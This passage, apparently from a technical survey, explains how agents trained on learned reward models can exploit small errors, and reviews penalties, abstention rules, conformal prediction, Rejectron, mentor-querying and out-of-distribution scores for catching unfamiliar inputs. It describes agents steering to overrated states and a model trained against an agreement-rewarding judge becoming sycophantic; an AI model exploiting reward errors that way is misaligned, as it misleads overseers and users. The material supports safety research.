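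With each method's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, an ordinary network accepted at least 99% of unfamiliar inputs made of noise multiplied by 10,000, and PreLoad accepted none. On more realistic unfamiliar images, PreLoad accepted an average of 1% when the network was trained on house numbers but 26% when it was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. An extra category without the squared score did about as well on the CIFAR-100 test, at 28%, so the example images probably account for most of the success there. Another method, which fits bell-shaped clusters to the network's internal numbers, also accepted none of the distant noise but accepted 66% of the unfamiliar images in the CIFAR-100 test. A guarantee about very distant inputs is therefore weak evidence that a network will reject an ordinary but unfamiliar picture, such as a robot's first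 view of a staircase.

### A small average error can produce the worst policy

An agent can learn a bad policy even when no input is extreme, if it can reach just one state that the reward model scores too highly. The usual measure of the harm is *regret*, the true reward of the best possible policy minus that of the policy the agent learns.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent begins in a waiting state worth 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, say 1 in 100, and takes the agent to a stepping stone worth −1. There it can stay, or move on to a goal worth, say, 20, after which it returns to the waiting state. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the most any policy can average.

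Suppose people label the states this policy visits, and the reward model learns every value correctly except the stepping stone's, which it scores at +1 instead of −1. The policy spends only 1 step in 102 there, so the model's average error is 2/102, or about 0.02, and its scores correlate with the true reward at 0.995 over the labelled states. But the model gives 1 per step for staying on the stepping stone and only 0.21 per step for making round trips. An agent trained to maximise this score stays on the stepping stone and earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. If attempts to leave the waiting state succeeded only once in 10,000 tries, the average error would be 0.0002, but the trained policy would be just as bad.

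Marklund and colleagues attribute this error to something other than having too few judgements of a rare state, so more labels would not necessarily correct it. People may prefer a clip that ends on the stepping stone because they expect the goal to come next, but the standard formula credits that preference to the stepping stone itself. The researchers proved that in their example the agent can learn the worst policy even from an unlimited number of such comparisons.

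Low average error guarantees low regret if the labels cover every state well enough. Suppose each state makes up at least a share p of the labelled data and the average error is δ. Then the error at any one state is at most δ/p. The model's estimate of the best policy's reward can be too low by at most δ/p per step, and its estimate for the agent's policy can be too high by at most δ/p, so the regret per step is at most 2δ/p.

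With 100 equally common states, an average error of 0.001 keeps the regret below 0.2. With ten billion states, guaranteeing the same limit requires an average error of 10^−11, which no set of human labels will achieve. This is a worst-case bound, and real errors may be spread more evenly or lie in states the agent has no reason to visit.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that a reward model's error matters at the output that optimisation selects. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons does not measure this error. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the regret of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy led to policies with quite different regret.

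### What penalties for changing the policy can repair

The usual precaution is to penalise the new policy for departing from the old one, whose behaviour the labels cover best. For language models, the penalty is usually the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. With this penalty, the ideal result of training gives each output a probability proportional to

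old probability × exp(β × score),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a model that nearly always gives a good reply, worth 0, but sometimes gives a bad one, worth −1. If the bad replies have a total probability of 1 in 1,000 and the reward model wrongly scores them at +1, its mean squared error on the old model's replies is only 0.004. Training raises the share of bad replies to about 0.3% with β = 1 and to 96% with β = 10. A strong penalty (a small β) is safe here, but it would hold back a rare reply that was truly better just as much.

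The size of the largest errors matters too. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a score of a million to a reply that the old policy produces once in a billion times. A new policy that produces it once in 100,000 times raises the average score by 10, with a KL divergence below 0.0001. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare only slowly, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence and are no more useful than the old policy. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true quality, and that quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can make the true quality arbitrarily high. The two reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, but they think real errors are probably not independent of quality.

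Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a guarantee for a different penalty, which compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. If r is the correlation between the learned and true rewards under the old policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Each gain is a reward's average under the new policy minus its average under the old policy, divided by its standard deviation under the old policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (new frequency / old frequency) over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

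In the three-state example, the policy that stays on the stepping stone spends all its time in a state where the old policy spent 1 step in 102, so χ² is 101. The learned gain is 0.40 and the square-root penalty is about 1.00, so the formula guarantees only that the true gain is at least −0.60. The true gain is also −0.60. Subtracting the penalty during training would therefore make this policy score worse than the old one.

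The guarantee rules out doing worse than the old policy but doesn't ensure any improvement, and setting the penalty correctly requires an estimate of r. It also doesn't cover a policy that enters states the old one never visited, so it cannot help an agent that must explore new rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that almost no penalty on the choice of actions alone can give such a guarantee, because small changes in action can add up to very different states. In a diabetes treatment simulator, their learned policy gave slightly less insulin at each step because its training reward favoured low cost, and glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. The old policy's true reward was about −73,000. Training without a penalty lowered it to −599,000, the best KL penalty on actions gave −73,000, and the best chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave −48,000.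 The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

Penalties leave the reward model's errors in place. Dandapanthula and colleagues correct them before training by collecting labels on outputs that the optimised model might produce. They tested this on a model that answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, using a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels chosen by their method reduced it to 2.1%. The method assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's score in a precise sense, which the researchers acknowledge typically can't be checked.

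## What can be proved about rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Even with penalties and corrections, a feedback network still produces an output for every state it receives. The alternative is to discard some of those outputs. In 1957, C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, published a rule for choosing which ones to discard. It is the best possible rule if we know how likely each output is to be wrong.

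### Chow's rule

Let a wrong judgement have a loss of 1, a rejection a loss of c and a correct judgement a loss of 0. If the probability of error on a state is e, the expected loss is e if the system uses its output and c if it rejects the state. Chow's rule is therefore to reject whenever e is greater than c. If the loss from asking a person is a twentieth of the loss from a wrong judgement, the system should reject every state where the probability of error is above 5%.

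Chow's rule has the lowest possible average loss if e is the true probability of error. In practice, people usually estimate e as 1 minus the network's softmax confidence. The small ReLU network described earlier had labelled states between 0 and 3, and its confidence was 0.73 at x = 2 and 0.993 at x = 10. With c = 0.05, Chow's rule rejects the state at 2, which lies among the labelled ones, and accepts the state at 10, which lies far outside them. The estimated chance of error at 10 is only 0.007, but this estimate is as much an extrapolation as the judgement it is supposed to check.

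### Conformal prediction needs new states like the old ones

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, replaces the network's estimate of its own errors with a count over labelled states that the network did not train on. With 99 such states, the method computes a misfit score for each one, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the person's label. The 90th smallest score is the cutoff. For a new state, the method keeps every label whose misfit score is no higher than the cutoff. If exactly one label remains, the method uses it, and otherwise it rejects the state.

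The labels kept for a new state include the person's label with a probability of at least 90%. This is because the new state's misfit score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 when ranked with the other 99, if it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The 90% guarantee holds even for a very bad network, which will keep both labels most of the time.

The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 states is equally probable. Independent draws from a single source satisfy it, but an agent in training breaks it, because the labelled states came from an earlier policy than the new ones. The 90% is also an average over states, so the method could miss the right label on every state of one kind, as long as that kind makes up no more than 10% of the labelled source. If training leads the agent to visit only those states, the success rate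 falls to zero.

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the guarantee by weighting the misfit scores. The weight for each state is the ratio of how often it occurs now to how often it occurred before, which must be known in advance. If the old policy could never have reached a state, the ratio is infinite and the method has to keep every label, so it correctly rejects the state.

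The same counting can set the threshold for a familiarity score. A threshold that rejects 5 of every 100 held-out states will reject about 5% of future states from the same source. This does not bound the rate of false acceptances, which depends on unfamiliar states that nobody has sampled.

### Answering only where all the remaining rules agree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) makes no assumption about where new inputs come from, so an adversary may choose every one. The learner starts with a set of possible rules, one of which is true. For each input, it must either give an accurate answer or reply "I don't know", after which it receives the label. If it gives one wrong answer, the whole run fails. The chance of failure and the number of "I don't know" replies must each stay below a set limit.

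A threshold on a line shows how much a learner must reject if it can never be wrong. Each state is a number between 0 and 1, and a person calls it bad below some threshold and good at or above it. The person has labelled 0.2 bad and 0.7 good, so the threshold is above 0.2 and at most 0.7. The learner can safely accept 0.9, which is good wherever the threshold lies. It must reject every state between 0.2 and 0.7, because each could be good or bad depending on the threshold. For example, 0.69 is good if the threshold is 0.5 and bad if it is 0.695, so the learner must reject it even though it is twenty times closer than 0.9 to the state labelled good.

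The general method is to keep a list of all rules that fit the labels so far. If the rules all agree on an input, the learner gives their shared answer. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and uses the person's label for that input to remove the rules that were wrong. This removes at least one rule each time, so a learner that starts with 1,000 possible thresholds outputs "I don't know" at most 999 times. A learner that could choose its own questions would need only about ten, because it could halve the list with each one. But here the inputs may arrive in the worst order, for example by moving down from 0.7 one small step at a time, with the person calling each state good. If the threshold can be any real number, the learner may keep outputting "I don't know" forever.

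Forbidding all errors can greatly increase the number of labels a learner needs. Suppose each state has n yes-or-no features, and the person approves only if certain features are all present. Li and colleagues note that a learner that guesses "no" when it is uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a learner that is not allowed to guess can need on the order of 2^(n/2) labels. For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million labels.

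However, a strong assumption about the person's rule can justify answers far from any label. In one of their examples, the cost of a road is a weighted sum of three features, and the agent does not know the weights. After observing a cost of 3 on a road with features (1, 1, 1) and 1 on a road with features (1, 0, 0), it can work out that a road with features (0, 1, 1) costs 2, though it has never used one. The cost of (0, 0, 1) is still unknown. With d weights, the agent needs at most d labels. But people don't judge a Breakout screen by a weighted sum of its pixels, so this assumption is of little use there.

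The learner also needs more labels when people disagree. The bound in *Knows What It Knows* requires 185 labels on a single state to predict the share of people who would approve of it to within 0.1, with 95% reliability. The framework still suits learning agents better than conformal prediction does, because its guarantee holds even when the learner's own answers influence which states come next.

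### Using unlabelled examples of the new inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) made the problem easier by allowing a few errors and giving the learner unlabelled new inputs. The learner receives n labelled inputs from a source P and n unlabelled inputs from a new source Q, and returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. *PQ learning* requires that, with high probability, the share of P that the learner rejects and the share of Q that it accepts and misjudges add up to at most ε. P and Q can be any two sources, but the person must judge both by the same rule, which must belong to a known class.

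Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled inputs.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on all the labelled inputs and disagrees with it on as many of the accepted new inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees on more than a share ε of the new inputs, reject every input on which it differs from h, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

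Each round rejects more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

In the threshold example, suppose h puts the threshold at 0.45, ε is 1%, and 300 of 1,000 new states lie between 0.45 and 0.7. A rule with its threshold at 0.7 fits the same labels and disagrees with h on all 300, so Rejectron rejects that range. If only 5 of the new states lie between 0.2 and 0.45, the remaining rules that fit the labels disagree with h on at most 5 states, which is below 1%, so Rejectron accepts those 5. It may be wrong about them, and a "knows what it knows" learner would have rejected them.

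In the proof, the true rule is itself one of the possible rivals, because it fits all the labels. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted new inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on them, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a labelled input, which implies that it rejects few other inputs from P.

The size of the guarantee depends on the *VC dimension* d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* of P and misjudges at most a share 2ε* of Q, where

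ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For thresholds, ε* is about 0.067 with δ = 0.05 and the 20,000 labels that Saunders and colleagues used in Pong. The learner then rejects at most 7% of P and misjudges at most 13% of Q. With d = 100, ε* is 0.65 and the limit on errors is above 100%, so the limit is uninformative. Neural networks typically have a VC dimension far larger than the number of labels people can give. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can do much better in general. Apart from constants, it takes d/ε² labels to bring the two rates down to a total of ε, compared with d/ε when new inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones. For ε = 0.01, the first number is a hundred times the second.

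Labelling errors weaken the result further. If even the best rule in the class disagrees with a share η of the labels, no learner can guarantee a total below about √η, again ignoring constants. For η = 5%, √η is about 22%.

Finding the best rival can also take too much computing. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) explains that if P can be any source, PQ learning is as hard as a long-standing open problem, even for rules that just require certain features to be present. (The title does not refer to Chow's rule.) The paper gives much faster algorithms for a known and regular P, such as the uniform distribution, but a game's screens do not follow such a distribution. In practice, people often use disagreement within an ensemble as a rough version of Rejectron's test.

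### Why the limit on rejections applies to the old inputs

It may seem strange that PQ learning limits rejections on P, when the system will be working on Q. But if a robot that has only driven on flat floors moves to a building full of staircases, it should reject nearly everything it sees. No algorithm can promise both few errors and few rejections there. What Goldwasser and colleagues can prove is that

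rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + total variation distance,

where the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. If P and Q have nothing in common, the distance is 1 and the inequality allows the system to reject everything.

A second inequality is more useful when an agent's policy has changed only moderately. It covers the states that the new policy visits at most ten times as often as the old one did. If Rejectron rejects 1% of P, then the states it rejects from this group make up at most 10% of Q.

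The unlabelled batch is necessary because many errors can come from the same input. A spammer who finds one image that a filter misjudges can send it thousands of times. Each copy may look ordinary, and only the number of copies in the batch reveals the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues imitated this by finding handwritten test letters that a classifier misjudged and repeating them many times. They also added capital letters to the test set of a classifier trained on lowercase ones. A version of Rejectron that does not use labels was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were repeated errors or capitals.

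A learning agent can unintentionally do the same as the spammer by repeatedly returning to a state that the feedback network overrates. Rejectron is well suited to catching this, but only after the agent has produced a batch of such states. Every change of policy also creates a new Q. One run of the algorithm can cover k sources if the target total is set to ε/(k + 1), but with 99 sources this requires about 10,000 times as many labels. The learner would also need samples from all 99 sources at the start, which an agent cannot supply because its later policies depend on the feedback it gets from earlier ones.

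### Stopping a run at the first disagreement

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended the disagreement test from single inputs to whole runs of an agent. An expert demonstrates a task in a training environment, where the learner sees both states and actions. The same expert then does the task in a changed environment, where the learner sees only the states. Public dashcam videos, for example, show the road but not how the driver turned the steering wheel.

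The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy to run from those that reproduce every demonstrated action, and uses the unlabelled runs to help choose a small group of the others as validators. The agent stops at the first state where any validator would take a different action from the policy being run. Until the agent first departs from what the expert would do, it passes through the same states and performs equally well, so it only needs to stop before that point. The algorithm can therefore check a run as a whole. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would multiply the number of demonstrations the bound requires by the square of the run's length.

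For policies without randomness, two bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Leaving out a small term for inexact computation, they are

share of training runs stopped ≤ Z / m

extra cost in the new environment before stopping ≤ C × (η + √(2ηZ / n) + 3Z / n).

Here m is the number of demonstrations, n is the number of unlabelled runs, and C is the highest possible cost of a run. A smaller η means more validators. Z is about (2/η) × log₂(5/δ) × ln(number of candidate policies).

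With a million candidate policies, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Z is about 1,950. Given 200,000 runs of each kind, the agent stops in at most 1% of training runs, and its extra cost in the new environment is at most 17% of C. Goel and colleagues used only 30 demonstrations in their experiments. With so few, the first bound for a million policies would be above 1 at any useful η, so the experiments test a practical approximation and do not confirm the theorem.

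In those experiments the expert, a trained program, took over whenever the agent stopped. This closed 99.8% of the performance gap between the unaided agent and the expert for a pendulum that had become 40% heavier, 61% in the Atari game Space Invaders, and 51% for a walking robot with weakened motors. The agent stopped in 2% to 6% of runs in the training environments. A simpler rule, which stops the agent when enough members of an ensemble disagree, did about as well in four of the five tasks.

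A disagreement test can miss problems. In one version of the game Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training state, so copies trained on these demonstrations never disagreed and the agent never stopped. When the researchers gave the walking robot a single shove at the start, stopping recovered none of the lost performance, because the states that followed looked like those in training.

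SeqRejectron needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, which may not exist before the agent goes there. It also doesn't limit how often the agent stops in that environment, and after a large change the agent may stop in nearly every run. SeqRejectron would be hard to use for an agent meant to discover better behaviour than the expert's, because no recording of the expert contains the states this behaviour leads to.

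### Asking a mentor when the state is far from earlier questions

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not require a sample of the new states. At any step, the agent can ask a human mentor, who replies with the action they would take. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at a step when the agent takes action a in state x. The chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of these numbers over all steps, and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never observes μ and learns only from the mentor's replies.

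To learn anything about a new state from an old one, the agent needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalisation*. If π(x) is the mentor's action in state x, then for some number L and all states x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is how much the risk of catastrophe changes when, in state x, one copies what the mentor did in state x′. The right side is L times the distance between the states. If L is 0.1 and the states are 0.05 apart, copying the mentor's action raises the risk by at most 0.005.

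This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. This is true even when the agent knows L and each state is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the line is divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is completely safe in each. With L = 1, the other action's risk can reach 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section and average 1 in 40,000 across it. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections without an answer. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times in those sections, and its chance of getting through all of those actions safely is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

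The mentor in this example follows a rule as complicated as a list of 10,000 coin tosses. Plaut and colleagues instead assumed that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension, and that the states do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. They proved that both the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero as the number of steps grows. A stricter limit on the class makes the condition on the states unnecessary.

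The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight of those that contradict the mentor. At each step it proposes an action from a policy chosen according to these weights. It then finds the closest earlier input for which the mentor gave that action. If the distance between that input and the current one is greater than a limit r, the algorithm asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. The weights limit the number of wrong actions, and local generalisation ensures that each one adds at most L × r to the risk. For longer runs the algorithm uses a smaller r, chosen so that the total added risk still shrinks.

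### Environments where mistakes are permanent

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also earn reward and can never start over. In their example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither cannot tell them apart and cannot go back after trying one, but asking the mentor solves this problem.

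They assume that local generalisation also applies to transitions, so copying the mentor's action from a nearby state gives nearly the same probabilities for the next state as the mentor's action in the current state would. They then prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero. The mentor's reward is measured from the same starting state but along the mentor's own path, so an agent that ruins its situation early gets no credit for making the best of it afterwards.

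Apart from constants and logarithms, both quantities shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions of the state. The agent needs 10^(2n + 2) steps for this factor to fall to 0.1, which is a million steps for n = 2 and 10^22 for n = 10. If n could be as low as 26, the lowest of Pope and colleagues' estimates for ImageNet, the agent would need 10^54 steps. The covering number is again the cause, since the agent must ask about states throughout the space. The paper suggests that labels collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

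### When no known distance fits

Local generalisation can fail even when the distance measure seems natural. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rises sharply for spots larger than 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm need different treatment despite being almost the same size. They answer that a better description of the spots would place these two far apart, and that the agent doesn't need that description as long as it can obtain the distance to the nearest earlier question.

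The inequality can hold for the pixels of a game and still be useless. Two Breakout states can differ only in the position of the ball, yet require the paddle to move left in one and right in the other to save it. With pixel values between 0 and 1, at most 32 numbers change, so the states are at most √32 (about 5.7) apart. If the wrong move is sure to lose the ball, and this counts as a catastrophe, L must be at least 1/5.7, or about 0.18. To keep the added risk below 1%, the agent would need to have already asked about a state within about 0.06 of the current one. Changing one pixel from black to white moves the state by 1, so the agent would have to ask about almost every new screen.

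A distance measured inside a network has the opposite weakness: it may be zero between a staircase and a striped floor. If the two need different actions, no value of L satisfies the inequality, and the theorem gives no limit on the harm. Plaut and colleagues proved that without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even with a simple class of policies and well-spread states.

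The 2025 paper acknowledges that exact distances of the right kind amount to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. This is the approach's weakest point, because the theorems show how to use such a detector safely but not how to build one, which is most of the original problem.

### When a detector cannot be learned

In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether a learner can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. Later inputs are a mix from the familiar source and an unfamiliar one, in unknown proportions. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best result its class of rules allows for every pair of sources under consideration.

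If the two sources can overlap, detection is not learnable. When both sometimes produce the same screen, whether it is better to accept or reject that screen depends on which source produces it more often, and this cannot be learned from familiar examples. Even without overlap, detection is not learnable for classes of finite VC dimension whose rules can accept unlimited numbers of inputs. For fully connected networks, it is learnable without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Atari states meet this condition, since there are 256^28,224 of them, but learnability in this sense allows for unlimited data.

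In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) found similar limits for the probability that a familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than an unfamiliar one. This measure doesn't depend on a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't be the only source of the difficulty. They conclude that no single detector will work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the absence of overlap is not enough to guarantee that OOD detection can be learned, because unfamiliar inputs can still lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones. If a gap wider than a known distance τ separates the two, one can accept an input when it lies within τ of a familiar example and reject it otherwise. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and false rejections become rare as examples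 fill the familiar region. If that region has a limited size, one can also calculate in advance how many examples are enough, although this number grows like the covering number. Sufficiently smooth probability densities can replace the gap as an assumption.

A gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is plausible when a detector is tested on telling photographs of animals from photographs of house numbers. This may help explain why detectors often do better on such tests than the pessimistic theorems suggest. A gap is much less plausible for a learning agent, because its policy changes a little at a time and the first unfamiliar states it reaches are likely to lie right next to labelled ones.

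| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | lowest average cost of errors and rejections | the true probability of error is known for every state |
| Conformal prediction | the kept labels include the person's at a chosen rate | labelled and new states are exchangeable |
| "Knows what it knows" learning | almost no wrong answers and a limited number of rejections | the person's rule is in a known, suitable class; a label follows every rejection |
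| Rejectron | few errors on new inputs and few rejections on the old source | the rule is the same for both sources and in a class of limited VC dimension; unlabelled new inputs are available |
| SeqRejectron | little extra cost before stopping and few stops in training | the expert's policy is in a known class; unlabelled expert runs from the new environment are available |
| Asking a mentor | regret and the share of steps with questions go to zero | the mentor is always available and has a policy in a known, limited class; distances satisfy local generalisation; states are well spread or the class is stricter |
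| Accepting within τ of an example | no false acceptances, and few false rejections with enough examples | a gap wider than a known τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs |

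## How familiarity is scored, and how the scores do on test datasets

A rule that accepts every input within τ of an example requires a way to measure distance, which the theorems do not specify. In practice, researchers usually compute a familiarity score from a network they have already trained, then test the score on images of things that were not in the network's training data.

Papers most often report *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Many papers also report the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold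 is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

### Scores from one network's outputs

The simplest familiarity score is softmax confidence, the largest of the probabilities the network gives to its categories:

s(x) = max over c of p(c|x).

This score requires no extra computation. Its main weakness is that a low value can mean either an unfamiliar input or an ordinary borderline case.

Softmax also discards the overall size of the raw scores. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give the same confidence, 0.88, as raw scores of 12 and 10. The *energy* score, log Σ exp(raw score), keeps this information and is about 2.1 for the first pair and 12.1 for the second. This helps when unfamiliar inputs produce small raw scores, which they often do. However, a ReLU network's raw scores grow without limit once inputs are far enough from the data.

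### Disagreement between several networks

An ensemble can separate the two meanings of an output of 0.5. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the networks give to "good". Let H(p) be the entropy of a prediction, which runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even split. The disagreement is

H(average of the p's) − average of the H(p)'s.

If two networks both output 0.5, the entropy of their average prediction and the average of their individual entropies are both 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. If one outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average prediction is still 0.5 and its entropy is still 1 bit, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits.

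Networks trained in exactly the same way would never disagree, so their training has to differ. Starting each one from different random weights is often enough. Researchers can also train each network on a *bootstrap sample*, which is n labels drawn at random from the original n, with repeats allowed, so each network misses about 37% of the labels. Training ten networks takes ten times as much computation as training one. Using separate heads on a shared network takes less, but the heads all work from the same features (the numbers in the network's last shared layer). If a staircase and a striped floor produce identical features, each head gives the same output for both.

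The main weakness of an ensemble is that its members may agree by accident where there are no labels. *Random priors* are meant to prevent this. Each member's output is the sum of a trained network and a second network whose random weights never change. Training cancels out the random part only at the labelled states, so the members should differ elsewhere. How much they differ depends on how large the researcher makes the random part.

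Dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed as an uncertainty measure in 2016, needs only one network. Each run leaves out a random selection of units, and the spread of the outputs over many runs is the score. The spread depends partly on how the output is split among the units, which has little to do with how many labels are nearby. Suppose each run drops half the units and doubles the rest. If 100 units contribute 0.02 each to a raw score of 2, the standard deviation is 0.2, but if one unit contributes all of it, the standard deviation is 2.

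*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis, varies the weights only in directions that leave the outputs on the training data about the same. For example, if a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₂ is 0 in every labelled state, w₂ can take any value without affecting the labelled outputs. Predictions for a new state with x₂ = 1 therefore vary widely, while those for a state with x₂ = 0 barely change.

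### Distance from the labelled states

Distance scores compare the features of a new state, h(x), with those of labelled states. The nearest-neighbour score is minus the distance from h(x) to the closest labelled state, or to the k-th closest. The Mahalanobis score uses the centre μ_c of each category instead:

s(x) = −min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how familiar features vary around their centres. If the features' standard deviation is 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a step of 3 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 36 in the second.

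Both scores are weakened by features that are irrelevant to the particular kind of unfamiliar input being tested. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) kept only the directions that best separated ImageNet photographs from a given unfamiliar set. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But directions chosen for one unfamiliar set did worse on others, and choosing them requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs in advance.

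Distance and disagreement scores can give opposite results. Suppose a robot follows its owner, and its state x is the distance between them in metres. The owner has labelled 0, 1 and 2 as bad, because the robot was too close, and 4, 5 and 6 as good. Three networks fit these labels. Each gives "good" the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−5(x − t))), where t is 2.4 for the first network, 3.0 for the second and 3.6 for the third.

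| New state | Probabilities of "good" | Disagreement | Distance to nearest labelled state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.48 bits | 1 |
| 10 metres | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00 bits | 4 |

An ensemble that rejects states with a disagreement above 0.1 bits accepts a state at 10 metres and rejects one at 3 metres. A nearest-neighbour rule that rejects states more than 2 metres from the nearest label does the reverse. If the owner thinks a robot 10 metres away has fallen behind, the ensemble has made a false acceptance, because all three of its networks learned that farther is better and no label contradicted this. But if the owner is happy with any distance above 4 metres, the nearest-neighbour rule has made a false rejection.

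At 3 metres, the nearest-neighbour rule accepts a state halfway between a good label and a bad one, which the ensemble correctly rejects. Using both scores would reject this state and the one at 10 metres. Random priors might also make the networks disagree at 10 metres, but the raw scores there are between 32 and 38, so the priors' contribution would have to be about that large.

### Gaussian processes and feature collapse

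A Gaussian process converts distance into uncertainty. It assumes that the true scores of two states are more closely correlated the nearer the states are, for example with a correlation of exp(−d²/2ℓ²) at distance d. With one exact label, the share of the original variance that remains at distance d is

1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²).

This is 0 at the labelled state, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. The length ℓ has to suit the problem. An exact calculation with n labels takes time proportional to n³, so faster approximations replace the labelled states with a few representative points. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) needed only ten such points for CIFAR-10, and their model ran 3% slower than an ordinary network. An ensemble or dropout needs several runs for each input, which they point out can be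 too slow for real-time decisions.

For images, Gaussian processes usually measure distance between features, which makes them vulnerable to *feature collapse*. Training a network to distinguish only cars from trucks doesn't require it to separate dogs from either, so it may map a dog to the same features as a truck. Any score computed from those features will then be the same for the dog as for a familiar truck. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost completely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

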